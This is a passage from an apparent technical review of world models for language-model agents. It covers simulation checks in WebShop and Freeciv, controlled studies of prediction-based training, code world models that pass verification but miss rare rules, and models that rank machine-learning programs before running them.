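Results also vary widely between agents, which the average does not show. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated episode but in only 69% of the replays. The researchers explain that weaker agents take actions that GPT-4o rarely took in the training recordings, so the model has to predict unfamiliar cases. In ScienceWorld, they replaced 4,000 GPT-4o episodes with 1,000 from each of four agents, none of which was GPT-4o-mini. This raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

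The same kind of model helped agents avoid irreversible mistakes in WebShop, where buying a product ends the episode. Each agent simulated the purchase first and went ahead only if the model predicted success, with a limit on the number of checks. With at most two checks, the success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% for GPT-4-turbo, from 51.0% to 53.3% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven agents improved at every limit tested, though allowing more checks did not always help more.

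This contrasts with Word2World's result in WebShop, where success fell by more than half. The model in the PatchWorld comparison was smaller, but how the agent used it probably mattered too. In the purchase test, the model only had to predict whether one action would succeed. In the PatchWorld comparison, the model choosing the action had to rank many actions from descriptions of the pages they might lead to, and most of those actions could not complete the task immediately.

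### Forecasts and advice in a strategy game

A world model can also help an agent by suggesting a better plan. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, studied this in Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. They first tested eleven language models on three kinds of question:

- forecasting quantities and events from reports of earlier turns
- inferring hidden facts, such as how aggressive each civilization is
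- predicting the effect of a change, such as giving a civilization more gold

GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities, but it ranked the civilizations' hidden traits no better than chance. In the main setting, every model estimated effect sizes less accurately than a rule that always predicts no effect. Extending recent trends can be enough to predict observations, but not to predict the effects of interventions.

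Next, the researchers tested four of the models as advisers. The same agent wrote a plan, received a forecast and advice, and could then revise the plan. They carried out each plan four times for 20 turns in 36 worlds, and compared the final scores with those from plans the agent had revised without help. The forecasting scale below runs from 0 for a simple baseline to 100% for an estimated ceiling:

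| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Gain in game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | +0.19 |

Opus and Sol gave larger average gains than Kimi, although Kimi was the best forecaster of the four. The gains rank in the same order as the scores for hidden facts, but four advisers are too few to establish a pattern. The 95% interval for each gain includes zero. The difference between Opus and Kimi is clearer, at 1.94 points with an interval from 0.55 to 3.54.

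In one case, the agent had decided to abandon two cities because it took a figure of 1.00 to mean it would certainly lose them. Opus pointed out that this was the probability of losing the cities if an enemy attacked, and suggested buying a defender for a third city. The revised plan scored an average of 22 points more than the original and ended with two more cities. But Opus had predicted that the original plan would score between 132 and 174, and it scored between 83 and 111. The researchers chose this case because the advice had worked, so it shows only that a model can give good advice despite a poor forecast. In another case, Sol recommended precautions against a threat that never appeared, and the revised plan scored 8 points less than the original.

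The advisers produced useful plans, but their forecasts were not reliable enough to identify them. Choosing among the available plans by forecast alone gave no clear gain for any adviser. When the researchers chose plans by trial runs in the game instead, including the advisers' plans among the options raised the score by 2.36 points.

### Training an agent on wrong observations

Developers also train the agent itself to predict the results of actions, hoping that it will then choose better actions even without a separate planner. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a language model for predictions that resemble the real next observation. In ALFWorld, this training raised prediction accuracy from 16.8% to 76.2%, and task success rose from 13.0% to 32.6%.

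Better prediction may not have caused the increase in success, because the training could have changed the model in other ways. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each training example, the model wrote eight predictions, and the training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers compared four conditions:

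- No training.
- True observations: a prediction earned a reward of 1 if it was similar enough in meaning to the real next observation, and 0 otherwise.
- Mismatched observations: the reward worked the same way, but the target was a real observation from a different training example.
- Coin flips: each prediction earned 0 or 1 at random.

The three trained versions used the same prompts, settings and number of training steps. Che and colleagues then had each version attempt every ALFWorld task 64 times, both with and without a list of the available actions. Another language model judged the accuracy of the predictions. The table gives percentages, and "64 attempts" means the share of tasks solved at least once:

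| Training | Prediction accuracy | One attempt, with list | 64 attempts, with list | One attempt, no list | 64 attempts, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| True observations | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 8.95 | 52.92 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.52 | 70.80 |
| Coin flips | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 14.34 | 74.09 |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting observations but kept 89% of the gain in single-attempt success with the list. Training on coin flips kept 73% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on learning what each action leads to.

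### What the controls isolate

Comparing true and mismatched observations isolates the link between an action and its result. Mismatched targets are still real ALFWorld observations, so a model can learn from them how the environment describes things. Rewarding the model by coin flip removes this information too.

Che and colleagues also tested whether each prediction had to receive its own score. They calculated the usual rewards, then shuffled them among the eight predictions for each example. When the rewards were based on true observations, shuffling lowered single-attempt success with the list from 37.30% to 28.43%. When they were based on mismatched observations, shuffling lowered success from 34.55% to 31.72%, although prediction accuracy rose from 27.25% to 49.58%. Rewarding predictions for resembling the wrong observation was therefore more useful than assigning the same rewards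 at random, perhaps because it still taught the model something about the environment's language.

With the list, the untrained agent failed to carry out a valid action in 63% of its steps, compared with 14% to 20% for the three trained versions. The share of steps spent repeating the same cycle of observations and actions fell from 25% to about 2% or 3%, and the trained agents compared alternatives more often in their written reasoning. These changes could explain much of the gain in success, but the experiment does not show why random rewards produce them.

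With the list, training on true observations gave the highest success rate on a single attempt, but its lead over training on mismatched observations disappeared by eight attempts. Without the list, it gave the worst results of the three kinds of training. The agent failed to carry out a valid action in 65% of its steps, compared with 50% after training on mismatched observations. Predicting what a valid command will do evidently did not teach the model to write valid commands as well as the other training did.

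The results in ScienceWorld were similar, though success was rare. Training on true observations raised prediction accuracy from 36.67% to 71.67% and gave the highest single-attempt success rate, 1.65%. But after 64 attempts, the agent trained on true observations had solved 11.5% of the tasks, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 16.0% for coin flips. Che and colleagues also tried coin-flip training on VisualWebArena, where agents use websites through screenshots. The number of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80 out of 201 (34.8% to 39.8%).

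### How far the audit's results extend

The audit used models with about 7 billion parameters, and its comparison of true and mismatched observations covered only text games. A larger model that already writes valid commands and rarely gets stuck would have less to gain from training of any kind, so correct predictions might account for more of its improvement. The researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling tasks rather than repeating the training, so another training run could change the smaller differences.

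A language model judged prediction accuracy. In ALFWorld, true observations raised it by only 11 points in the audit, compared with 59 points in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*. Although the two papers tested different samples and may have applied different standards, the audit's ALFWorld result may be weak evidence of what a very large improvement in accuracy would do. Baselines also varied. The same untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 11.5% of ALFWorld tasks in the audit and 17.7% in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026).

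Other experiments suggest that learning to predict can help an agent act. In *From Word to World*, agents that first learned to predict observations reached higher final success in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld after reinforcement learning. But this comparison had no mismatched or random control, so the extra training could have helped for the reasons Che and colleagues identified. In the same paper, 1,000 successful episodes generated inside the world model were about as useful for training a ScienceWorld agent as 1,000 real ones. This is stronger evidence that an accurate model is useful, because the simulated episodes would teach the agent the wrong actions if the model often mispredicted which actions worked.

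Prakhar Gupta and colleagues found a more direct link in a 2025 study using Rubik's cubes. They trained language models to predict the true state of the cube and measured how accurately they could read that state from the models' internal activity. Models with more accurate readings improved more in later reinforcement learning.

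## A game program that passed verification and lost

A language model that predicts every observation afresh can make a new mistake at each step. A code world model avoids this. The language model writes the environment's rules as a program, as in PatchWorld, and the planner runs it. The program gives the same answer every time, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* points out that people can inspect and check it separately from the language model. But a check only covers the situations tested. In one experiment, programs passed a check with 100% accuracy and then lost games because they lacked a rule that random play rarely triggers.

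### How a language model writes a game

Nicola Dainese and colleagues introduced code world models in 2024 for single-agent tasks. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues extended them to two-player games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games played with random moves. Gemini wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, detect the end of the game and return the score.

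The software then turned each recorded move into tests of whether the program gives the right next state, legal moves and reward. When a test failed, the language model received the error message and revised the program, until every test passed or the model reached its call limit. To choose each move, the agent used the program to run 1,000 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, the planner that MuZero uses.

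In the five games without hidden information, every program passed. Lehrach and colleagues also tested the programs on 10,000 new transitions, from games in which some players moved at random and others used tree search. The programs were perfect in four games and 99.93% accurate in backgammon.

The agent played ten games, five of them with hidden information, and beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. These results are weaker evidence of the programs' quality than they seem, because Gemini often failed to make a legal move. It forfeited 189 of 200 games of generalised chess, a chess variant on a small board. In gin rummy, the program was only 75% accurate on new transitions, but the agent still won because Gemini forfeited almost every game.

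An opponent that runs the same search on the true rules is a better test. Lehrach and colleagues conclude that neither side clearly won at any of the five games without hidden information, but in their detailed results the agent lost 185 of 200 games of backgammon. The results do not show whether the program's 0.07% error rate caused these losses.

### Small games where random checks were enough

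Aguilar Martín (2026) asked in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* whether a program that passes a check on random play is good enough for planning. The first answer was yes for small games with complete written rules.

Two small OpenAI models wrote programs for three games: tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board, an abstract board game called Trike, and the chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues, in which each player has infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5×5 board and wins by capturing the enemy general. Each model made five attempts at each game, using 40 random games both to revise the program and to check the final version. Of the 30 programs, 23 passed. These were also correct or nearly correct in the positions that tree search visited, where accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points lower than in the random games.

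Ordinary tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely. Aguilar Martín took one program that had passed verification, compared it with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions, and found no error that could affect a planner.

The check would miss a rule that matters in skilled play only if that rule were rare in random games. Aguilar Martín tried several extra rules in Connect Four and found none like this. Every rule with a strong effect on skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games, so a check with 40 games would almost certainly include one that the rule decided.

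### A tiebreak that random games rarely reach

The army game was more promising. Among games between two tree-search players, 43% reached the 100-move limit, compared with 3% between random players. Aguilar Martín therefore added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still alive at the limit. Without it, such a game is a draw.

The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Aguilar Martín estimates that it decides about half of competent games, meaning games played by the tree search. That estimate looks too high, because the tiebreak can only decide games that reach the limit, and 43% and 28% of competent games did so in two measurements from the same paper.

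To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín first used a handwritten program that was correct except for the tiebreak. One player planned with this program and the other with the true rules, both using 600 simulations per move. With draws counting as half a win, the player using the program scored 0.404 over 2,400 games. When both players had the true rules, the corresponding score was 0.495. The missing rule therefore lowered the score by 0.091, with a 95% interval from 0.065 to 0.117.

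The faulty program was still right in more than 98% of the positions its search visited. It was wrong only in positions at the move limit where one side had more pieces, and these made up less than 1% of the positions visited. As with the unsafe bridge in the first section, a few important errors barely changed the average accuracy.

If the program wrongly predicts a draw at the limit, a player who is ahead has no reason to protect the extra pieces. A player who is behind may try to reach the limit, expecting a draw where the true result is a loss, which is a form of model exploitation.

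In the next test, GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs from rules that left out the tiebreak. In 10 of 20 attempts, the tiebreak decided at least one of the recorded games. None of those programs passed, because they gave the wrong result for those games. In the other 10 attempts, the records contained no sign of the tiebreak, and 9 programs passed, while the tenth failed because of unrelated errors.

The 9 programs that passed scored 0.345, which was 0.154 below the 0.499 scored by a player with the true rules. The gap was smaller for the handwritten program, at 0.091, perhaps because the generated programs had other faults. When the written rules included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed and the gap was only 0.024.

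Aguilar Martín designed the tiebreak to be rare in random play and important in skilled play. The experiment therefore shows that a program can pass a perfect check and play worse, but not how often this happens with ordinary rules.

### How likely a check is to miss a rule

Suppose a rule affects the result of a random game with probability r. A single game shows no sign of the rule with probability 1 − r. If the check uses N independent random games, the chance that none of them shows it is (1 − r)^N. A program without the rule can pass only in that case, so the expected loss from using such a program is

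danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

For the tiebreak, r is 0.0253. A 40-game check misses the rule with probability 0.9747^40, or about 36%. Multiplying that probability by the play cost of 0.091 gives an expected loss of about 0.033 per game.

Changing the move limit changes how rare the tiebreak is. Aguilar Martín calculated the danger for several limits, using a rounded play cost of 0.12:

| Move limit | Random games the tiebreak decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Danger with 40 games | Danger with 80 games |
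|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 0.092 | 0.070 |

The table assumes that the play cost is the same at every limit. Some evidence supports this. As the limit rose from 30 to 100 moves, the share of competent games that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%, with differences within the margin of error. The share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%.

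Checking more random games helps if the rule is not too rare. About 180 games would reduce the chance of missing this tiebreak to 1%. For a rule that affects one random game in 10,000, reaching 1% would take about 46,000 games.

The formula explains when random checks fail, but a developer cannot easily use it to judge a particular program. A developer who is unaware that a rule is missing also does not know its r or how much its absence hurts play.

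### Why an error needs a query to do harm

Aguilar Martín also proves an upper limit on the play cost. Suppose a program is correct except in some set of positions E. Let q be the probability that the planner asks the program about a position in E at least once during a game. Then

play cost ≤ q

To see why, suppose the same game is played twice, once with the true rules and once with the faulty program. The planner and the opponent use the same random numbers both times. The rules and the program give identical results until the planner first queries a position in E, so the players make identical moves until then. The final scores are therefore the same unless the planner queries such a position, in which case they differ by at most 1, the difference between a win and a loss. The planner queries one in a fraction q of games, so the average difference is at most q.

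The simulation lemma requires a small error in every state, but in this case errors in positions the planner never searches do no harm, however large they are. The planner does search many positions that never occur in the game, so a check based only on skilled players' moves can miss positions that affect its choice of move.

The bound is probably not very informative for the army game. The planner finishes each simulation by playing random moves to the end. The tiebreak decides about 2.5% of random games, so the 600 simulations before the first move will almost certainly include at least one such game, which would make q close to 1. The measured loss is 0.091. Evidently most wrong answers do not change the result, and the bound cannot account for this.

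### Showing the language model examples of the missing rule

If the written rules are incomplete, one might hope that the language model could learn the missing rule from recorded games. Aguilar Martín tried several ways of supplying examples. One was DAgger, a method in which the current agent plays, the developer records the correct result for each position it reaches, and the model trains on the growing collection. Here, the language model rewrote its program instead of training. The score is again against a player with the true rules, so 0.50 would be equal play:

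| Information beyond the incomplete rules | Examples of the tiebreak | Accuracy on the check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random games only | 0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Some competent games | About 2 | 99.96% | 0.28 |
| DAgger, three rounds | Up to 11 | 99.4–99.7% in two rounds | 0.28–0.42 |
| Artificial positions, smaller model | 120 | 91.6% | 0.35 |
| Artificial positions, larger model | 120 | 0.4% | 0.05 |
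| Positions from real play, smaller model | 54 | 95.9% | 0.35 |
| Positions from real play, larger model | 54 | 95.9% | 0.42 |
| The complete rules and artificial positions | 120 | 100% | 0.53 |

(In the artificial-position tests, a few of the 120 examples did not actually show the tiebreak deciding the game.)

The examples exposed the problem, since accuracy fell below 100% once the check included them. But no program contained the tiebreak until Aguilar Martín added it to the written rules. The larger model did especially badly with the artificial positions, which could not arise in real play. It broke correct parts of the program when trying to fit them.

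Each row comes from one attempt and 30 or 40 games, so the scores are rough. For example, a score of 0.28 over 40 games has a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.43. The failure to learn the tiebreak rule is better established. In a separate experiment with 120 attempts, the language models received 40, 120 or 200 random games, plus new games at each revision, and none of the resulting programs included the rule.

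Aguilar Martín then found a flaw in that experiment. The error messages were cut off after 200 characters and did not include the correct result, so they had shown the language model almost nothing of the rule. Aguilar Martín ran 12 more attempts with the correct results in the messages, but all 12 programs still lacked the tiebreak. In 9 of them, the model corrected everything else and stopped at about 99.9% accuracy.

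Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. In small tests of other models, Qwen3-Coder failed all three attempts and Claude Sonnet failed both of its attempts. In one attempt, Claude identified the contradictory results but concluded that a draw at the limit matched the written rules. This suggests that a model may fail because it follows the specification over the evidence, rather than because it cannot work out the rule.

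*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) reports another obstacle, found in a simulation of a software team that ships features, fixes bugs and builds up technical debt. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote a perfectly accurate program from the written rules, but when it saw only 1,000 recorded transitions instead, its program was right in 43% of test cases. Models with 20 and 30 billion parameters did no better. The recordings came from random actions, which rarely produced enough debt to show how debt causes bugs.

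Choosing actions deliberately helped identify the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues gave a simple elimination procedure 108 candidate rules and had it choose the action that would best distinguish them. It identified the correct rule in all five tests, after 11 transitions on average. With random actions, it failed to identify two of the five rules. This approach needs a list of candidates that includes the correct rule, which Aguilar Martín's language models did not have, although they did have informative examples.

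### Beacon and the missing expert game

In games with hidden information, a code world model also needs a belief function, which takes what a player has observed and lists the hidden states that are still possible, such as the cards an opponent might hold. An error in this function can have the same effect as a missing rule. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon to show this.

Each player in Beacon has a hidden type, 0 or 1. The players take turns making eight moves each. On every turn, one of the two possible moves is safe and the other loses the game immediately. The player's type determines which move is safe. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type. A correct guess beats a wrong one, and the game is a draw if both are right or both are wrong. A competent player can guess easily, because the opponent's safe moves reveal the opponent's type.

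Aguilar Martín wrote a belief function that is correct until the final round and then reports the opposite type. Two random players both survive to the final round with probability (1/2)^16, or 1 in 65,536. A check with 2,000 random games therefore has a 97% chance of never reaching that round. The check made 8,156 comparisons and found no errors.

Competent players always reach the final round, where the faulty function makes the player using it guess wrong. That player lost all 1,200 test games. When both players had the correct function, all 1,200 games were draws.

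Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between two planners that used the true rules. The check now found 4 errors in 8,190 comparisons and rejected the function. A program that explored the deepest positions first also found the error, after examining 17 states. However, Beacon is unusually easy to explore because every unsafe move ends the game. In most games, the number of positions grows too quickly for such a program to check them all.

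If N random games produce no errors, one can be 95% confident that the errors affect no more than about 3/N of random games. If the faulty positions came up in more than a fraction ε of games, the chance of N clean games would be below e^(−εN), which is 5% when ε is about 3/N. For 2,000 clean random games, the limit is 0.15%. The errors in Beacon were within this limit, affecting 0.0015% of random games, but they affected every competent game. If 1,000 of the 2,000 games had been competent, a clean result would have limited the errors to 0.3% of competent games with the same confidence.

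This guarantee requires the developer to finalize the program before drawing the test games. It also requires a source of competent play, which an agent still learning the rules may not have. Aguilar Martín used a planner that already had the true rules.

Checking transitions alone would not have helped, because they don't depend on the belief function. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre square from both players. When the written rules did not mention the hidden square, the language model's program still predicted every transition correctly but gave players the right observation in only 2% of cases.

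### Checks that do not rely on random play

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) combines 100 random games with about five scenarios per game. A language model writes the scenarios from the rules to cover special cases, such as a win, an illegal move or a draw at the turn limit. These scenarios could catch a program that ignores a written tiebreak, even if random players rarely reach it, but they could not reveal that a program lacks a tiebreak if the written rules also omit it.

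Schwoebel and colleagues compared several programs for the same world. Across 900 comparisons, the wrong answers were exactly those that differed from the majority. But they warn that this method fails if most programs share a mistake. It would have failed for the army game, where every program written from the incomplete rules lacked the tiebreak.

A developer can also test programs by planning with them. *Mind-Studio* (2026) compares world models for partially observable games by giving each one to the same planner, so that planner differences do not affect the results. It also selects recorded transitions that show rules at work, such as an object changing, so that repeated movement does not fill most of the language model's input.

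### Valid programs that describe a different game

A generated program can run without errors and still describe the wrong game. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to describe nine small games in a formal format. Each language model described each game three times, producing 135 game models in total. The researchers first checked that these were mechanically valid, for example that the probabilities added up to 1 and every action led to a defined state, and 134 passed.

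They then compared each game model with a handwritten reference version, ignoring differences in names and order. Only 28 matched exactly. The average F1 was 0.366, where 1 means the two have the same structure over the first three moves. Results also varied between attempts with identical prompts, and only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game gave an exact match in all three attempts.

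The most common fault was extra structure. Claude Opus 5 produced a valid model every time but had the lowest average F1, at 0.171. In one game, the instructions allowed only the listed bids, but Claude added new bid levels and produced a model with 101 states. A planner using this model could choose a bid the game does not allow.

Other differences may be harmless. A model that splits one state into two equivalent ones gets a lower F1, but it can still be value equivalent to the reference and lead to the same choices. Djaffal and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalises valid differences in detail, and they did not test planning. Twenty-eight models matched the reference exactly, but the other 106 valid models would not necessarily lead to bad decisions.

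### When verified code matched the true simulator

Schwoebel and colleagues did test planning, and their result shows how well a correct program can work. In the simulated software team, the planner looks three steps ahead, takes the best action and plans again. After 12 steps, the score is the number of features shipped, minus the bugs and half the technical debt:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Planning with the true simulator | 7.5 |
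| Planning with the generated program | 7.5 |
| Simple rule without planning | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Planning with a language model's predictions | 0.0 |

The first two scores are equal because the generated program matched the true rules exactly and so gave the planner the same predictions. The language model's score is harder to interpret because its predictions were so slow that the planner looked only two steps ahead. The software also could not read some of the model's replies, and treated those as if the action had changed nothing.

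High accuracy on familiar cases was not enough to match the program. In a wider comparison, a model that had memorised 10,000 random transitions correctly predicted every test case of ordinary size but none with values ten times larger. Planning with it scored 5.7.

Schwoebel and colleagues call a program "verified" if it runs and respects conditions that the developer has declared. A verified program can still contain incorrect rules. When a weaker model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, all of them passed, although none followed the rules exactly.

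The worlds in the planning tests were also simple. When the researchers increased the number of interacting rules, the accuracy of programs written by the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 100% with four rules to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. Larger models can handle more, but they also have limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a perfect program for generalised chess in about five calls, but after 500 calls it still had not captured the rules of gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase.

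## Choosing between machine-learning programs without predicting their runs

A generated game program can answer thousands of queries before each move, but agents that do machine-learning research have no simulator that fast. To find out how good a candidate program is, they have to run it, which usually means training a model and can take hours. Several groups have therefore tried to pick the best candidates before running them. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should learn this choice directly instead of predicting what each run would produce. The paper's model chooses far better than general-purpose language models do. However, models that predict outcomes have also helped agents, especially when those models can draw on records of real runs.

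### Searching over programs

AIDE is an agent that builds a tree of programs. A language model writes a few drafts, then repeatedly fixes a broken program or improves the best one so far. After each change, AIDE runs the new program to get its validation score, measured on data held back from training. ML-Master works similarly but explores the tree in the style of Monte Carlo tree search. Both agents discard most of the programs they run. On MLE-bench, a benchmark of Kaggle machine-learning competitions, a single run can take up to nine hours. According to *DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026), ML-Master spends over 86% of its execution time training models.

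*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForeAgent, a version of AIDE designed to avoid most of these runs. ForeAgent writes ten candidates for each improvement, and a language model compares them two at a time. For each pair, the model reads the task, a report on the data and both candidates, reasons about how they would perform, and picks the one it expects to do better. ForeAgent then runs only the candidate that ranks first.

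The researchers tested such choices on 18,438 pairs of programs from 26 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models of the time did no better than chance at a related task, predicting which of two research ideas would work better. Real runs are also an imperfect guide, since the program with the better validation score has the better final test score in only 72.2% of pairs. Even with such a weak selector, ForeAgent reached its peak performance on five tasks in about a sixth of AIDE's time and beat about 6% more human competitors than AIDE did.

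### Why a predicted run adds no evidence

Lee and colleagues' first theorem limits what any such prediction can achieve. Suppose that, given everything in the task description, the data report and the code, the first of two programs has a 70% chance of winning. The best direct choice is the first program, which is right 70% of the time. A language model might instead predict both runs in detail before deciding. Its prediction depends on the same text, and perhaps on its own random sampling, but not on what would happen in the real runs. If it ends up picking the first program with probability π, it is right with probability

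0.7π + 0.3(1 − π)

which is never more than 0.7. The same argument works for expected scores and for any number of candidates. However large the model is and however long it reasons, it cannot beat the best direct choice from the same inputs.

Nobody has that best selector, though, and the theorem doesn't show how a real model can get close to it. Reasoning may help a limited model use its inputs better. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.3% of the time with reasoning and 55.9% when it answered directly. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly benefited, scoring 53.1% with reasoning and 52.8% without it.

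The theorem also stops applying once the agent gathers new evidence, for example through a small trial run. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such evidence helps. Three leading language models read the code and earlier results for 1,000 pairs of programs and picked the better program between 64.7% and 67.4% of the time. When a model could first spend five minutes on trial runs, accuracy rose to 78.5%, and with four hours it reached 84.0%. The researchers then added this selection step to a research agent that had 24 hours for each of 20 tasks. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with reading alone and to 0.729 with five-minute trial runs.

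### A likelihood fit that picks the worse program

Predicting the whole run can also lead to worse choices than the inputs allow. Lee and colleagues show this with an invented log of eleven bits. The first bit records whether the program succeeded, and the other ten are irrelevant. The model may use only one rate per candidate, which has to serve as the probability of a 1 for all eleven bits. Maximum likelihood sets this rate to the average over the log:

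| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| True rate of each irrelevant bit | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fitted rate | (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 ≈ 0.16 | (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.85 |

The model therefore predicts success with probability 0.16 for the first candidate and 0.85 for the second. Choosing the candidate with the higher prediction selects the second every time, with a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Fitting the same model to the success bit alone would give 0.8 and 0.3, which leads to the right choice. With these numbers, even one irrelevant bit would cause the mistake, because the fitted rates would be 0.45 and 0.60.

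This very small model shows objective mismatch only because it is restricted to one rate. With a separate rate for each bit, it would learn the success rates correctly. The failure is therefore possible, but the example doesn't show that it is common. Real logs resemble the example in that a few words give the score and many more describe progress, but language models are far more flexible than this model.

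Lee and colleagues also use the simulation lemma to argue that a direct selector avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts a run stage by stage. The selector's own error could still be larger.

### ForeCritic

Lee and colleagues call their alternative a World Reward Model. It reads the task and the candidate programs and directly outputs either each program's chance of winning or its expected score. They built one, ForeCritic, from Kev-9B, a decision model with 9 billion parameters. They trained it on 5,000 of Zheng and colleagues' pairs, using the real test scores to label the winners. ForeCritic returns a probability for each program without writing any text.

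On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for Kev-9B before this training. Its probabilities were also reliable. It gave its pick a probability above 0.9 in 38% of pairs, and 95.2% of those picks were correct.

Many of the test programs had appeared in training as part of other pairs, so ForeCritic may partly have learned which programs are good. Its accuracy was 71.5% on the 501 pairs where it had seen neither program. Those pairs may be harder, since Kev-9B also did about six points worse on them. ForeCritic's overall accuracy also depends on which tasks supplied the most pairs, and it falls to 72.7% if all 26 tasks count equally.

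One might hope to make up for a weak selector by giving it more candidates. Lee and colleagues calculated how many it would need if true values and selector scores followed normal distributions with correlation ρ. Picking the highest-scoring of K candidates then gains, over an average candidate,

ρ · σ · e_K

where σ is the spread of true values and e_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, the same quantity as in the optimizer's curse. An accuracy of 79.4% on pairs corresponds to a ρ of 0.80, and 61.5% to 0.35. With eight candidates, e_K is 1.42 and the better selector gains 1.14σ. The weaker one needs 907 candidates to match that.

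The researchers then put ForeCritic into all three agents. In AIDE and ML-Master, its probabilities replaced the validation scores during the search, so these agents ran only the final program and any repairs. In ForeAgent, it replaced the language model that judged the candidates. They also tried Jev, another fast decision model, which was right on only 56.0% of pairs. The table gives averages over ten tasks:

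| Agent | Original score | Score with Jev | Score with ForeCritic | Original time | Time with ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 | 53 min | 12 min |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 62 min | 8 min |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 | 69 min | 15 min |

ForeCritic made the agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, and their average scores stayed almost the same or rose. With Jev, all three averages fell. The scores are rough evidence because each agent attempted each task once, and the average mixes measures on different scales, including three for which a lower number is better.

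### The same tasks and one fixed goal

All 26 tasks in the main test also appeared in ForeCritic's training. In a small test on 91 pairs of programs from ten tasks, nine of them new, ForeCritic was right 70.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 63.7%. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

ForeCritic also learned to predict only which program is likelier to get the better test score. Even a slightly different criterion can favor a different program. Suppose one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The second is likelier to score higher, but its expected score is only 0.31. A developer who cares about the expected score would need a different World Reward Model, and so would one who wants the best program that trains in under an hour. A model that predicts running time, errors and score could serve all these goals,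 because only the rule for using its predictions would have to change. Value-equivalent models have the same weakness as ForeCritic when the reward changes.

### Models that predict outcomes successfully

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a more general model with 4 billion parameters on data from about 497,000 real runs. It predicts everything a program would print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. On 1,700 new programs, a language-model judge found that the predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for a much larger DeepSeek model without this training. The predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one in 78.1% of cases. Some of these scores are easy to predict, since a baseline that predicted a typical result for each task was within 5% in 55.2% of cases.

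Ko and colleagues added the world model to AIDE and ran the agent three times on each of 17 tasks. At each step, the agent used predicted outputs to compare, revise or combine four candidates, then ran one program. AIDE alone reached an average leaderboard percentile of 45.4, and five versions with the world model reached 47.1 to 52.1. Only the largest of these gains is more than twice its standard error. The researchers then let the agent skip most real runs when the model was confident. The best version reached 55.4 and cut real execution from 9.9 to 5.7 hours per trial.

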